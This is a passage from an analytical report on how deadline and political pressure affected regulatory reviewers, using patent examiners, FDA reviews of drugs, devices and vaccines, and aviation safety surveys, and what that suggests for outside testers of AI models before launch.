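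Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them afterwards. Growing experience could also change how examiners decide, but it builds up gradually, while the hours allotted to each application fall suddenly on promotion. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications and that senior examiners had a 29% higher grant rate than junior ones.

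The extra patents that experienced examiners grant appear to include more mistakes, which suggests that their higher grant rate doesn't come only from wasting less time on weak objections. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review new work, Frakes and Wasserman checked what happened when someone later challenged the patents and how foreign patent offices had handled the same inventions. Both measures pointed to more mistakes. They also estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs alone. The patent office, at least, seems to give examiners much less time than would be best.

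These results are more persuasive than the drug studies in one respect, because the sample is very large and each examiner serves as their own comparison. But a shortage of time pushes patent examiners towards approval more directly than it pushes drug reviewers. Patent law requires the office to presume that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse is expected to grant it. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, and the drug stays off the market if its review overruns.

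### What patients gained from faster review

The 1992 act also brought useful drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that this earlier access was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies. In an earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), they converted the total gains into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also calculated that, even if the act was to blame for all the harm done by drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life.

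The figure for years of life saved is the economic gains divided by the dollar value of a year of life, not a count of patients who lived longer. Those gains seem to include company profits. At $100,000 per year of life, the consumers' share alone is 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still more than the estimated loss.

The estimated loss is the weaker half of the calculation, as the case of Vioxx shows. Merck sold this arthritis drug from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, based on voluntary reports to the FDA. In a 2005 Lancet paper, Graham and colleagues used medical records to estimate that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal, as they assumed, even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths.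 Philipson and colleagues used an average of 16 years of life lost per death, which would bring the total to more than 600,000 years, about twice their highest estimate of the act's benefits.

An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that this estimate of deaths came from a mathematical model and its assumptions. A slower review might also not have kept Vioxx off the market. If the FDA would have approved it anyway, the deaths can't be attributed to the deadlines, and the act still looks beneficial. Whether the act did more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how a few more months of review would have affected the decision on one widely used drug.

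In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the act and found no significant difference in how often they later received black-box warnings. They take this as evidence against the claim that faster review compromised safety. But if the corrected 2008 figures are right, and the deadlines raised the risk from 5% to 15% for a little over a quarter of drugs, the overall rate would rise only to about 8%. A comparison of 300 drugs from each period would miss such a rise more often than not. The added staff may also have improved other reviews. Deadlines could therefore make last-minute decisions worse even if the act as a whole left drugs about as safe as before and made them available sooner.

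Some people who campaigned for faster access to drugs came to doubt it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who lamented that faster access had released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. This complaint concerns the evidence the FDA required as well as the time it spent reviewing that evidence, so longer reviews would have addressed only part of it.

### Reading evidence and producing it

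Shortening the schedule affects drug reviewers and AI testers differently. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, the company has usually spent five to ten years testing it on people. The application can run to 100,000 pages, and the reviewers' main task is to check it. If they lose a month, the trial results still exist, and another scientist can examine them later.

AI testers produce much of their evidence during the testing window. If a company gives them five days instead of three weeks, they can't run the experiments planned for the other days. A cut of the same proportion may therefore do more damage in AI testing than in drug review. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model as soon as somebody discovers a hazard, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for five years. That advantage disappears if the company has published the model's parameters,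 or if the harm happens before anyone notices the hazard.

If the FDA misses its deadline, the drug still has to wait for approval. Most outside AI testers can't hold up a launch, so when their time runs out, the company can go ahead with or without their findings. Their position is closer to that of patent examiners, where unfinished work favours approval, so the patent results may be a better guide than the FDA results to the direction of their errors.

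To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to know when testers got access to each model and when they had to report, and would need a consistent count of the harms that followed. The drug studies had official approval dates for hundreds of products and still could not settle the size of the effect.

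## Surveys and experiments on pressure and dissent

Approval records show when reviewers made a decision, but not whether anyone pressured them to make it. To find out, researchers have surveyed reviewers anonymously. They have also run experiments in which some people work under time pressure or have to answer for their decisions.

### What drug reviewers reported

In late 2002, inspectors from the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), surveyed 846 of the agency's scientists, and 47% replied. The inspectors asked the scientists whether anyone had ever pressured them to approve a drug or recommend its approval despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. According to PEER's *FDA Scientist Survey Summary*, 18% said yes, and Fox News' *Survey* gives the count as 63 of the 360 who answered. The question did not distinguish a manager's order from a colleague's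 persistent argument, so some of the 63 may have been describing legitimate direction.

In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), 58% of respondents considered six months too short for reviewing a priority drug, while 25% said the same of ten months for a standard one. The inspectors warned that reviewers might keep disagreements to themselves to avoid slowing a review. But reviewers said in interviews that they did not ignore important information to meet deadlines, and 78% of respondents were confident in the agency's decisions about whether drugs work. The inspectors did not look for evidence of harm to the public, and they found none.

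The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), an advocacy group, asked 5,918 FDA scientists more directly about undue pressure. Of the 17% who replied, 18% said that someone had improperly asked them to leave out or change technical information or their own conclusions in an agency document for non-scientific reasons. Sixty-one percent of respondents knew of cases in which political appointees had interfered improperly in FDA decisions, but hundreds of scientists can know of the same notorious case, so that figure is a poor measure of how often interference happened.

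The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey in 2011. In *Voices of Scientists at the FDA*, 55% of respondents thought political interests had too much influence on the agency's final decisions, and 40% thought the same of business interests. In a 2018 survey by the group, 65% said their direct supervisors supported scientists who took defensible but politically contentious positions. One respondent wrote that nobody was faking data, but that the emphasis on approving drugs created pressure to play down safety information.

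Scientists also blame delays on causes other than political or commercial pressure. *Progress and Problems* (Anair and Mahmassani, 2015) reports a survey of four federal agencies in which FDA staff most often named the complexity of the issues as an obstacle to timely decisions. Staff across the agencies also complained of leaders who were reluctant to decide, which can delay a decision even when the technical team finishes on time.

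### What aviation safety staff reported

After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), commissioned the research organisation MITRE to survey its safety staff. The results, which appear in the House Transportation Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*, cover 1,814 of 7,147 staff, including 373 of the 1,311 in the service that certifies aircraft. (Boeing had surveyed its own certification staff in 2016, and investigators later obtained the answers.)

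MITRE asked staff whether they agreed that their organisation based safety decisions on data regardless of external pressures, such as those from industry or Congress. 30% agreed and 49% disagreed. Certification staff were the most critical. Across the three questions about outside influence, 56% of their answers were unfavourable, compared with 43% for all safety staff. They were also more likely to disagree that senior managers gave safety the right priority when making decisions (42% against 26%).

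When MITRE asked what prevented people from reporting safety concerns, 49% of respondents chose the belief that nobody would address the concerns, and 34% chose fear of retribution. The first reason fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which subordinates put in less effort when their findings are unlikely to affect the decision. Respondents were partly guessing at their colleagues' motives, though, and 69% said they felt comfortable reporting a concern themselves.

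Senior managers also chose fear much less often than staff without management duties did (5% compared with 34%), though only 26 senior managers replied. An overseer who asks only senior managers whether people are afraid to speak may be wrongly reassured.

MITRE also held focus groups with 93 employees and managers. Some said that companies pressed them to meet production deadlines and went over their heads to senior leaders or Congress if they refused. Some managers replied that technical staff followed the regulations too rigidly and did not understand the data behind decisions. Each side may have been right about different aircraft, but opinions alone are not enough to determine how often.

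Shepardson, a Reuters journalist, reported that the FAA's head told Congress it was "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted the agency took their concerns seriously. The situation may have improved since then. The US National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) reports that, after a 2023 survey, FAA officials told a National Academies committee that staff felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. But the FAA had changed the questions since the earlier survey, so comparing the two can't measure any improvement.

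### Who replies to a survey

In most of these surveys, the great majority of the people invited did not reply.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA scientists, 2002 | 846 | 47% | Has anyone pressured you to approve a drug despite reservations? | 18% yes |
| FDA scientists, 2006 | 5,918 | 17% | Has anyone asked you to alter findings for non-scientific reasons? | 18% yes |
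| FDA scientists, 2011 | 7,043 | 14% | How much influence do political interests have? | 55% too much |
| Scientists at four agencies, 2015 | 37,593 | 19% | How much consideration do political interests get? | 46% to 73% too much, depending on the agency |
| FDA scientists, 2018 | 9,378 | 4% | Do political interests hinder science-based decisions? | 32% yes |
| FAA safety staff, 2019 | 7,147 | 25% | Does the agency base safety decisions on data regardless of pressure? | 49% no |

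MITRE gives its overall results a margin of error of about two percentage points. That margin allows for chance, as if MITRE had drawn the respondents at random, but not for response bias, which arises when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Response bias could make the figures too high, because someone who has suffered interference has more reason to spend half an hour on a survey about it, especially one from a group that campaigns against interference. It could also make them too low, because frightened people may keep quiet even when a survey is anonymous. One participant in the FAA focus groups said that some colleagues had stayed away because they were afraid to speak out.

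Of the FDA scientists who answered the 2006 question, 18% said they had been asked to alter findings. The true share would be about 3% if none of those who didn't answer had been asked, and 86% if all of them had. For the 2002 question about pressure to approve drugs, the same calculation gives a range of 7% to 65%. Neither extreme is plausible, but even the lowest figures imply that dozens of FDA scientists had experienced such pressure. Regulators can get higher response rates, as the National Academies note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets replies from 70% or more of its staff.

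Low response rates also make trends hard to interpret. The number of FDA scientists who felt unable to voice concerns without fear of retaliation fell by 10% between 2006 and 2011. The agency may have improved, or different people may have answered the survey.

### AI company staff

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of staff at the leading AI companies in 2025 or 2026 with a known sample and response rate. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, instead asked the companies whether their whistleblowing policies cover pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns. At least one company answered that its policy does. A later questionnaire from the institute also asked about the power to investigate senior managers and to hire outside experts without approval.

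An employer's answers describe its rules but don't show how many employees know or would trust them. The campaign group AIWI complained that AI companies other than OpenAI had not published their whistleblowing policies, which left outsiders unable to judge them. Surveying testers anonymously about how much time they requested and received, and whether anyone asked them to change a finding, would cost very little compared with testing a model.

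### Gambles that happen to succeed

When managers cut a test short, often no harm follows, and they may conclude that the test was unnecessary. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people learn from near misses, which they define as events where chance helped avert a failure. Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, judged a fictional manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Because time was short, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

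Participants read one of three endings. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the Sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three, yet participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

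In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm, knowing that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. They gave everyone the same failure data but told only some that the rover had survived earlier storms. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) reports that about 75% of those who knew about these near misses chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, so the near misses seem to have made people more comfortable with the danger without changing their estimate of it.

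A rover's survival is only weak evidence that it is sturdy. If the chance of failure in each storm is 40%, a rover will still survive three storms about 22% of the time. Before both Space Shuttle accidents, NASA managers had grown used to warning signs on flights that returned safely.

An AI company could make the same mistake after two launches with shortened tests and no visible harm. Testers who delay a product that was safe all along may also draw the wrong lesson, crediting the delay when the product works well after launch.

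### Working faster

Several experiments have tested whether experts miss more when they hurry. In *Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read some body scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. They missed something important in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed. The task resembles safety testing because the radiologists were looking for dangers that might or might not be there, but five people is a very small sample.

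Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes doctors' diagnoses less accurate. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), ALQahtani and colleagues gave 42 trainee doctors written cases and told some of them after each case that they were behind schedule. Those doctors scored 0.33 for accuracy on average, against 0.51 for the others, and made 37% more errors. But in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues told about half of 204 trainees to work quickly and the rest to be careful and thorough, and both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right. Repeatedly telling people they are late may harm their judgment more than asking them to be quick, although the effect found in the smaller study could also be too large.

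It is even less clear whether hurried people accept more risk. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found in *Tempus Fugit* that time pressure made people more cautious when choosing between possible losses. In *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* (2017), Kirchler and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people in three countries and found that time pressure made them less cautious about losses. These experiments give little reason to expect that haste alone will make testers more or less cautious.

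One failed replication shows how such studies can mislead. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided quickly gave more money to a common project. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester and colleagues found essentially no difference, whereas the original data had shown one of 8.6 percentage points. Two thirds of the people told to hurry had missed the time limit. Leaving them out produced an apparent effect of about 10 points, probably because people who manage to answer quickly differ from those who don't. Researchers who compare drugs approved before and after a deadline face the same problem.

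In all these tasks, unlike in a release decision, participants worked alone for seconds or minutes on problems whose answers the experimenters already knew. They could not ask for another week, ask a colleague for help or add a safeguard, and nobody's career depended on what they found. Hurried testers may also run fewer tests instead of doing each one faster, so the laboratory error rates cannot predict how many more hazards testers would miss if they had less time. They do show that skilled people sometimes make substantially more mistakes when they rush.

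### Answering for how one decided

Expecting to explain a decision can improve it, but only under certain conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it. People who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves mostly defend what they did. People think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision, and whose opinion they cannot guess. A tester who reports to a chief executive with a launch date is not in that situation, because the tester already knows what the executive wants to hear.

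Researchers distinguish process accountability, or being judged on how one made a decision, from outcome accountability, or being judged on its results. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), people who had put money into a failing project were less inclined to commit more if they expected to be judged on their process. An overseer who has publicly promised a date is in a similar position, and might find it easier to move the date if the board asked how they made the decision.

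Later tests were less favourable to process accountability. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it improved judgments when participants could simply add up separate clues, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Pieces of safety evidence often depend on each other in this way. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, though the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of each advantage.

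The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold testers accountable for delays. In the earlier example, one product in ten had a serious hazard, so even a perfect test would find no serious hazard in the other nine. If a company judged its testers by whether each extra week turned up a hazard, it would blame them for many reasonable delays, and they might stop asking for more time. But testers judged only by whether anyone came to harm could protect themselves by testing for longer.

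Under process accountability, testers would say before the extra week what they expected it to reveal and why that was worth the wait. A reviewer could then object to a needless delay even if the tests later happened to find something. The company could also score testers' predictions, as in the tournament. Testers would state the chance that each extra test will find a serious problem, and the company would check whether problems turn up in about one in ten of the tests given a 10% chance. Scoring would be harder than in a tournament, where forecasters answer many questions and soon learn who was right, because a company may launch only a few models a year and never discover some of the hazards its testers missed.

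## Medical device and vaccine reviews: what the inquiries found

Most of the FDA staff who answered surveys were anonymous, so nobody could check their accounts against the files. Investigators have examined the files for a few reviews. The most thoroughly documented is the review of Menaflex, a knee implant that the FDA cleared in 2008 against the advice of everyone on its review team.

### The knee implant

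The meniscus is a pad of cartilage that cushions the knee, and surgeons often treat a torn one by cutting away the damaged part. ReGen Biologics, a New Jersey company, developed a crescent of cow collagen to reinforce the remaining cartilage and give new tissue something to grow on.

A company has two main routes to the American market for a new device. Under premarket approval, it must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually takes extensive clinical research. Under the quicker route, 510(k), it only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Because companies can compare each new device with the last, small differences add up. By the time ReGen used this route, the FDA had cleared surgical meshes for the lung, the spine and the shoulder.

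In the early 1990s, FDA reviewers told ReGen that its implant would probably need premarket approval. The company began a randomised trial against the usual surgery, but the early results did not support the implant's effectiveness, according to the agency's own inquiry, *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009). In December 2005, ReGen applied by a quicker route instead.

The FDA rejected that application in July 2006. One of the reviewers' concerns was that no mesh on the market had to withstand forces like those in the knee. The agency rejected a second application in August 2007. A year after surgery, patients with the implant had 73% of a meniscus, compared with the 50% that the FDA assumed for the other patients, but they did no better on measures of pain or function.

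ReGen had some grounds for its complaint of unfair treatment. In February 2006, reviewers met with the company without mentioning that they had rejected its application five days earlier. ReGen also objected that reviewers were comparing its implant with surgery when the law called for a comparison with other devices. The FDA's lawyers later advised that the agency had no legal basis for demanding proof of clinical benefit under the quicker route. The inquiry attributed these incidents to mistakes and confusion, but criticised the agency for never investigating the complaint.

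### How the pressure reached the reviewers

In December 2007, Democratic members of Congress from New Jersey began calling the FDA about the implant. The agency's head of legislative affairs described the pressure as the most extreme he had seen. The commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, a Republican appointee, met with ReGen for 90 minutes in January 2008. Afterwards, he told Daniel Schultz, the director of the FDA's device centre, to follow the science and apply the law. ReGen's political consultant was soon in almost daily contact with an official in the commissioner's office.

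That June, the company's medical consultants conceded that the trial showed no benefit for recent injuries but called the evidence for long-standing ones a "slam dunk". Schultz suggested a third application limited to long-standing injuries, and ReGen filed it in July. The commissioner pressed for a quick decision, and there was less time for each step.

| Step | Usual time | Time allowed for Menaflex |
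|---|---|---|
| Staff review of the application | Up to 90 days | 3 weeks |
| Convening a panel of outside experts | 3 months or longer | About half that |
| Panel members' reading time | 3 to 5 weeks | 1 week |
| Staff reviews after the panel met | Longer, according to reviewers | 2 days |

The third application still took nearly five months because Schultz chose to consult the outside panel, an unusual step for this kind of device. Reviewers were rushed even though the review overran its normal limit. In a list of 22 departures from normal practice, the FDA notes that they effectively had only several days for each of their two rounds of work.

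ReGen also asked the FDA to keep the reviewers from speaking at the panel meeting. Schultz agreed, fearing that the company would otherwise call the meeting tainted. An official from another office presented the case, and other staff replaced the lead reviewer's draft questions. The panel broadly agreed that the implant was safe and about as effective as the comparison devices. This was a low standard. One member said he knew of no evidence that the shoulder meshes used for comparison were particularly effective.

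All the reviewers still recommended rejection, as did a second group of FDA scientists who had studied the application without consulting them. But the head of the office that evaluates devices, who had written in September that the trial had failed to meet its main goals, now changed her recommendation. She told the inquiry that she had sensed the commissioner wanted a decision in ReGen's favour, and that she felt a duty to support Schultz. Schultz insisted that they had decided independently and that nobody had coerced him. One witness remembered the commissioner advising him to follow the panel because "this is going to blow up". The commissioner, von Eschenbach, declined to be interviewed.

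Schultz cleared the implant on 18 December 2008. The clearance also covered recent injuries, a use the reviewers had not assessed in the third application. His memorandum explaining the decision was dated two days later. Neither he nor the office head answered the reviewers' objections in their memoranda.

Schultz had the authority to override the reviewers, and the inquiry found that nobody had asked them to change their recommendations. The reviewers' statistical analyses and counts of adverse events also remained on record. The inquiry lacked an equally full account of why the senior officials disagreed, so it couldn't determine whether outside pressure had changed the outcome. The commissioner did put undue pressure on the time available for review, since his wish to finish by the end of the year and the calls from Congress had nothing to do with how long the evidence took to check.

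### Undoing the clearance

In March 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported on the lobbying. The FDA's new leadership then ordered the inquiry, followed by a fresh scientific review. The new reviewers also found that the implant was not equivalent to earlier devices. A second outside panel considered it generally safe but had doubts about its effectiveness.

In October 2010, the FDA announced that it should never have cleared Menaflex, because the implant was meant to grow replacement tissue while the earlier devices only repaired or reinforced existing tissue. ReGen, the manufacturer, titled its response *Device Manufacturer Says Politics, Not Science is Driving FDA's Actions*. The FDA formally withdrew the clearance in March 2011, and ReGen later went bankrupt.

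There is little sign that the implant injured patients. In its announcement, reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Determines ReGen Biologics, Inc.'s Knee Device Should Not Have Been Cleared*, the FDA advised that surgeons would generally not need to remove it. Rapp (2010), writing in a trade journal for orthopaedic surgeons, quotes two people who said that nobody had shown it to be unsafe. One of them, Stone, a surgeon who had used it, thought the FDA should have left it on sale and required a study of its effectiveness. But the original reviewers had worried about how many trial patients needed another operation or had the implant removed. Patients also faced a six-month recovery for an uncertain benefit. On this evidence, the clearance was hasty and probably wrong, but it was not a premature release because nobody has found a serious hazard.

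ReGen sued before its bankruptcy, and its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, took over the case. In *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the FDA had withdrawn the clearance unlawfully. Congress had set a procedure for changing a device's classification that required public notice and a chance to comment, but the FDA had relied instead on what it called its inherent authority to correct mistakes. The agency argued that political pressure had tainted the original decision. The majority found the review "perhaps imperfect" but short of misconduct, noting that members of Congress had lobbied on both sides and that no senior official had been disciplined. Judge Pillard dissented, objecting that the ruling would leave mistaken clearances in place unless the agency took a slow route to undo them.

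The FDA cleared the third application in less than five months but took another 27 to withdraw the clearance, and the court then found the withdrawal procedure unlawful. An overseer who hurries an approval, assuming the agency can always reverse it, may find the reversal much harder than the approval. ReGen also had a legitimate grievance, because it lost its American market through that unlawful procedure.

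### Reviewers who went outside the agency

While Schultz was preparing the panel meeting, other scientists in his centre wrote to the Democratic congressman John Dingell that managers had "ordered, intimidated and coerced" experts into changing their reviews and conclusions (FDA scientists, 2008), a more serious accusation than overriding them. According to a trade-press article republished by the National Whistleblower Center, eight people were behind the letter. The copy Dingell released conceals their names and the type of device involved.

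The scientists accepted that managers could overrule them, but said that managers who did so had to record their scientific reasons and take personal responsibility. They complained that managers had avoided this, and the contradictory documents an override leaves behind, by putting undue pressure on experts to change their findings. The Menaflex reviewers, however, all denied being asked to change a recommendation. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two groups worked on different devices.

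The commissioner had ordered an investigation after the group first wrote to him in May 2008. According to the letter, the official in charge called their evidence "compelling", but Schultz then made his own inquiries and told the group to "move forward". Some members said they had since faced removal or improper performance reviews.

In April 2009, FDA scientists wrote to President Obama about Menaflex and several other devices. They said a senior official had approved a breast cancer detection device after all the experts involved had recommended against it three times. The approval followed a phone call from a Republican congressman. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the call caused the approval.

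The FDA's response to leaks about these disputes did more to discourage complaints. In March 2010, the New York Times quoted internal documents about a GE Healthcare scanner, and GE complained that someone had revealed its confidential information. In April, the agency began running monitoring software on the computer of a scientist named in the article, and it later did the same to four of his colleagues. The software recorded every keystroke and took a screenshot every few seconds.

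Two investigations disagreed about how serious this was. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) found that managers had good reason to suspect leaks of confidential information. It found no evidence that they had set out to capture messages to Congress, but concluded that they should have sought legal advice before monitoring began. A report by Republican congressional staff, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), found that the software had captured messages to lawyers and Congress as well as draft whistleblower complaints, and that the monitoring was unlawful to the extent it covered protected disclosures. The captured material, about 80,000 documents, ended up on the public internet by mistake.

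Four of the five scientists lost their posts or received notice of removal, although one later returned temporarily. Neither investigation judged whether the scientists were right about the devices, so it remains unclear whether anyone was harmed because managers overruled them. Until the FDA adopted rules for monitoring staff in 2013, a reviewer who thought of writing to Congress had reason to fear that a manager would read the draft.

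### The 2020 vaccine guidance

In the autumn of 2020, the FDA's vaccine reviewers wanted companies to follow trial participants for a median of two months after their last dose before asking for emergency authorisation. This meant that at least half of the participants had to reach the two-month point. The reviewers chose this period because side effects caused by a vaccine usually appear within six weeks. The White House, which had to clear the written guidance, held it up. With a two-month wait, no vaccine was likely to qualify before the presidential election on 3 November.

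Most of the public account comes from an August 2022 report by the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. According to KFF Health News' *Reports Reveal Trump-Era Pressure On FDA Over Hydroxychloroquine*, the report found that the White House tried to block the collection of extra safety data so that vaccines would reach the public before the election. Axios' *House COVID panel documents Trump pressure campaign on FDA* (2022) says the report also describes a campaign to make the FDA authorise the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine after studies had found it ineffective against COVID-19 and potentially dangerous.

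In *Select Subcommittee Republicans' Findings and Democrats' Failures* (2022), Republican staff dismissed the subcommittee's work as a "hatchet against political adversaries". However, the subcommittee's central witness was Stephen Hahn, the commissioner President Trump had appointed, and the transcript, *Interview of Stephen M. Hahn, M.D* (2022), lists staff from both parties among those present. Hahn told them he had "totally supported the science" behind the guidance, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

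The White House could delay the guidance, but it did not control every document the FDA published. On 6 October, the agency put the two-month standard in a briefing paper for its outside vaccine advisers that it posted online. The White House cleared the guidance the same day. Blocking it would have achieved little, because the companies and the advisers already knew what the FDA would ask for.

Several other things helped the standard survive. The agency set it before anyone had seen the main trial results, so nobody could plausibly accuse reviewers of choosing it to block a particular vaccine. Hahn backed his staff, whereas von Eschenbach had pressed his to hurry. Unlike ReGen, which had spent a year trying to get around its reviewers, the vaccine companies did not fight the standard. Nine of them had publicly promised in September to wait for large trials that met the FDA's requirements,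 and they had reason to worry that people would refuse a vaccine that seemed rushed.

Publishing the briefing paper was probably the decisive step, since the White House gave way within hours. But it depended on Hahn, the commissioner, who could have removed the standard from the paper if he had wanted an earlier authorisation. The agency also had to publish something before a public meeting of advisers, so it had a reason to release the standard that it would not have had in a purely internal review.

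The wait did harm, since the virus was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by mid-November. Hedgeye, an investment research firm, points out that the guidance pushed any authorisation past the election. But the delay was probably much shorter than two months. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, did not announce that it worked until 9 November, and it applied on 20 November, soon after reaching the required follow-up. If the rest of its application was ready by 9 November, the follow-up requirement delayed it by 11 days.

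Those days allowed more complete evidence about common side effects to be collected, and perhaps raised public confidence. They could not have revealed the rare heart inflammation that doctors began to notice in young men the following year, because it affected too few people to stand out in a trial of about 40,000, however long the trial lasted. Its later discovery therefore does not show that the authorisation was premature.

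### The 2021 licence and boosters

The following year, under a Democratic president, the dispute was over how quickly the FDA should turn Pfizer's emergency authorisation into a full licence. The agency's target date was January 2022, but it granted the licence on 23 August 2021. About a week later, it announced that the two most senior officials in its vaccine review office, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, would leave.

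This time, Republicans wrote the main congressional report, a 29-page review of the FDA's handling of the vaccines that a House subcommittee under Thomas Massie published in 2024. According to The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, the subcommittee concluded that the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, and the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, Peter Marks, "removed the experts who voiced concerns" and finished the licensing to meet a White House deadline. Massie said that "politics overruled science", according to Heartland Daily News (2024), which also leans right.

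Senior officials applied undue pressure if they replaced the reviewers because of their findings, but the decision is easier to defend if the reason was that the work was going too slowly during an emergency. Speed mattered because the Delta variant was filling hospitals that August, and some unvaccinated people had told pollsters that a full licence would make them more willing to have the vaccine. A licence also made it easier for employers and the armed forces to require vaccination. An elected government may pursue that goal, but that goal had no bearing on whether the evidence was sufficient.

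It is hard to trace any harm to the earlier licence. Very many Americans had already received the vaccine, and reviewers had months of safety reports. The FDA had also added a warning about heart inflammation in June. The earlier licence mainly affected people who got vaccinated because of it or because an employer then required vaccination. Some of them will have avoided serious illness, and a few will have suffered side effects.

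On 18 August, before the reviewers had finished, the White House announced that adults could start getting a third dose, or booster, in the week of 20 September, subject to the FDA's agreement. Gruber, Krause and other scientists argued in the Lancet that the general population did not yet need boosters. At an April 2022 congressional hearing, *Ensuring Scientific Integrity at Our Nation's Public Health Agencies*, the Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks submitted a report that attributed the resignations to the booster plan.

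On 17 September, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then supported them for older people and those at high risk. The agency largely followed that advice a few days later and did not authorise boosters for all adults until November. As in 2020, a public meeting of advisers made it harder for the White House to get everything it wanted on the date it had chosen. The Menaflex panel had the opposite effect, perhaps because the reviewers could not address its members, who had only a week to read the file.

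Democrats wrote the main report on the Trump White House, and Republicans wrote the one on the Biden White House. Each party had an incentive to make the other's conduct look worse, and neither examined its own side as closely. The two reports therefore cannot show which administration interfered more. The dates, votes and published guidance are more reliable because anyone can check them.

### Reviews in one or two months

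In June 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced vouchers that promise selected drug companies a decision within one to two months, instead of the usual 10 to 12. The agency awards the vouchers for drugs that serve what it considers national priorities. A team of specialists studies each application and then meets for a day to discuss it.

Part of the time saved comes from counting the review from a later date. Companies must send their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so reviewers have longer with those parts than the stated review time. They may still have only weeks with the final clinical results. The FDA also reserved the right to take longer if the data were incomplete or ambiguous.

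In January 2026, the Associated Press reported that the programme had alarmed current and former staff. It also reported that reviewers of an anti-obesity pill had been told they could skip some regulatory steps to meet the deadline, and that senior officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign approvals. The health department replied that the programme put rigorous scientific review first. The staff spoke anonymously, so their accounts are harder to check than the signed memoranda in the Menaflex files.

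Internal documents that Reuters obtained give firmer evidence that reviewers could still slow a decision. Reuters reported the same month that the FDA had delayed its decisions on two voucher drugs after agency scientists raised concerns, including about the death of a patient who had taken one of them. The programme's first approvals came only in December 2025. As with Vioxx, serious harm can take years to discover, so the absence of a known disaster in the programme's first months is weak evidence that its reviews are thorough enough.

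## Boeing 737 MAX: what the investigations found

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not recover.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It is one party's reading of the evidence, although the committee published many of the emails and interviews it used. Those documents concern three relationships that people often treat as one: Boeing executives' power over Boeing engineers, Boeing's influence over the FAA, and FAA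 managers' power over FAA specialists.

### Certification by the manufacturer's own employees

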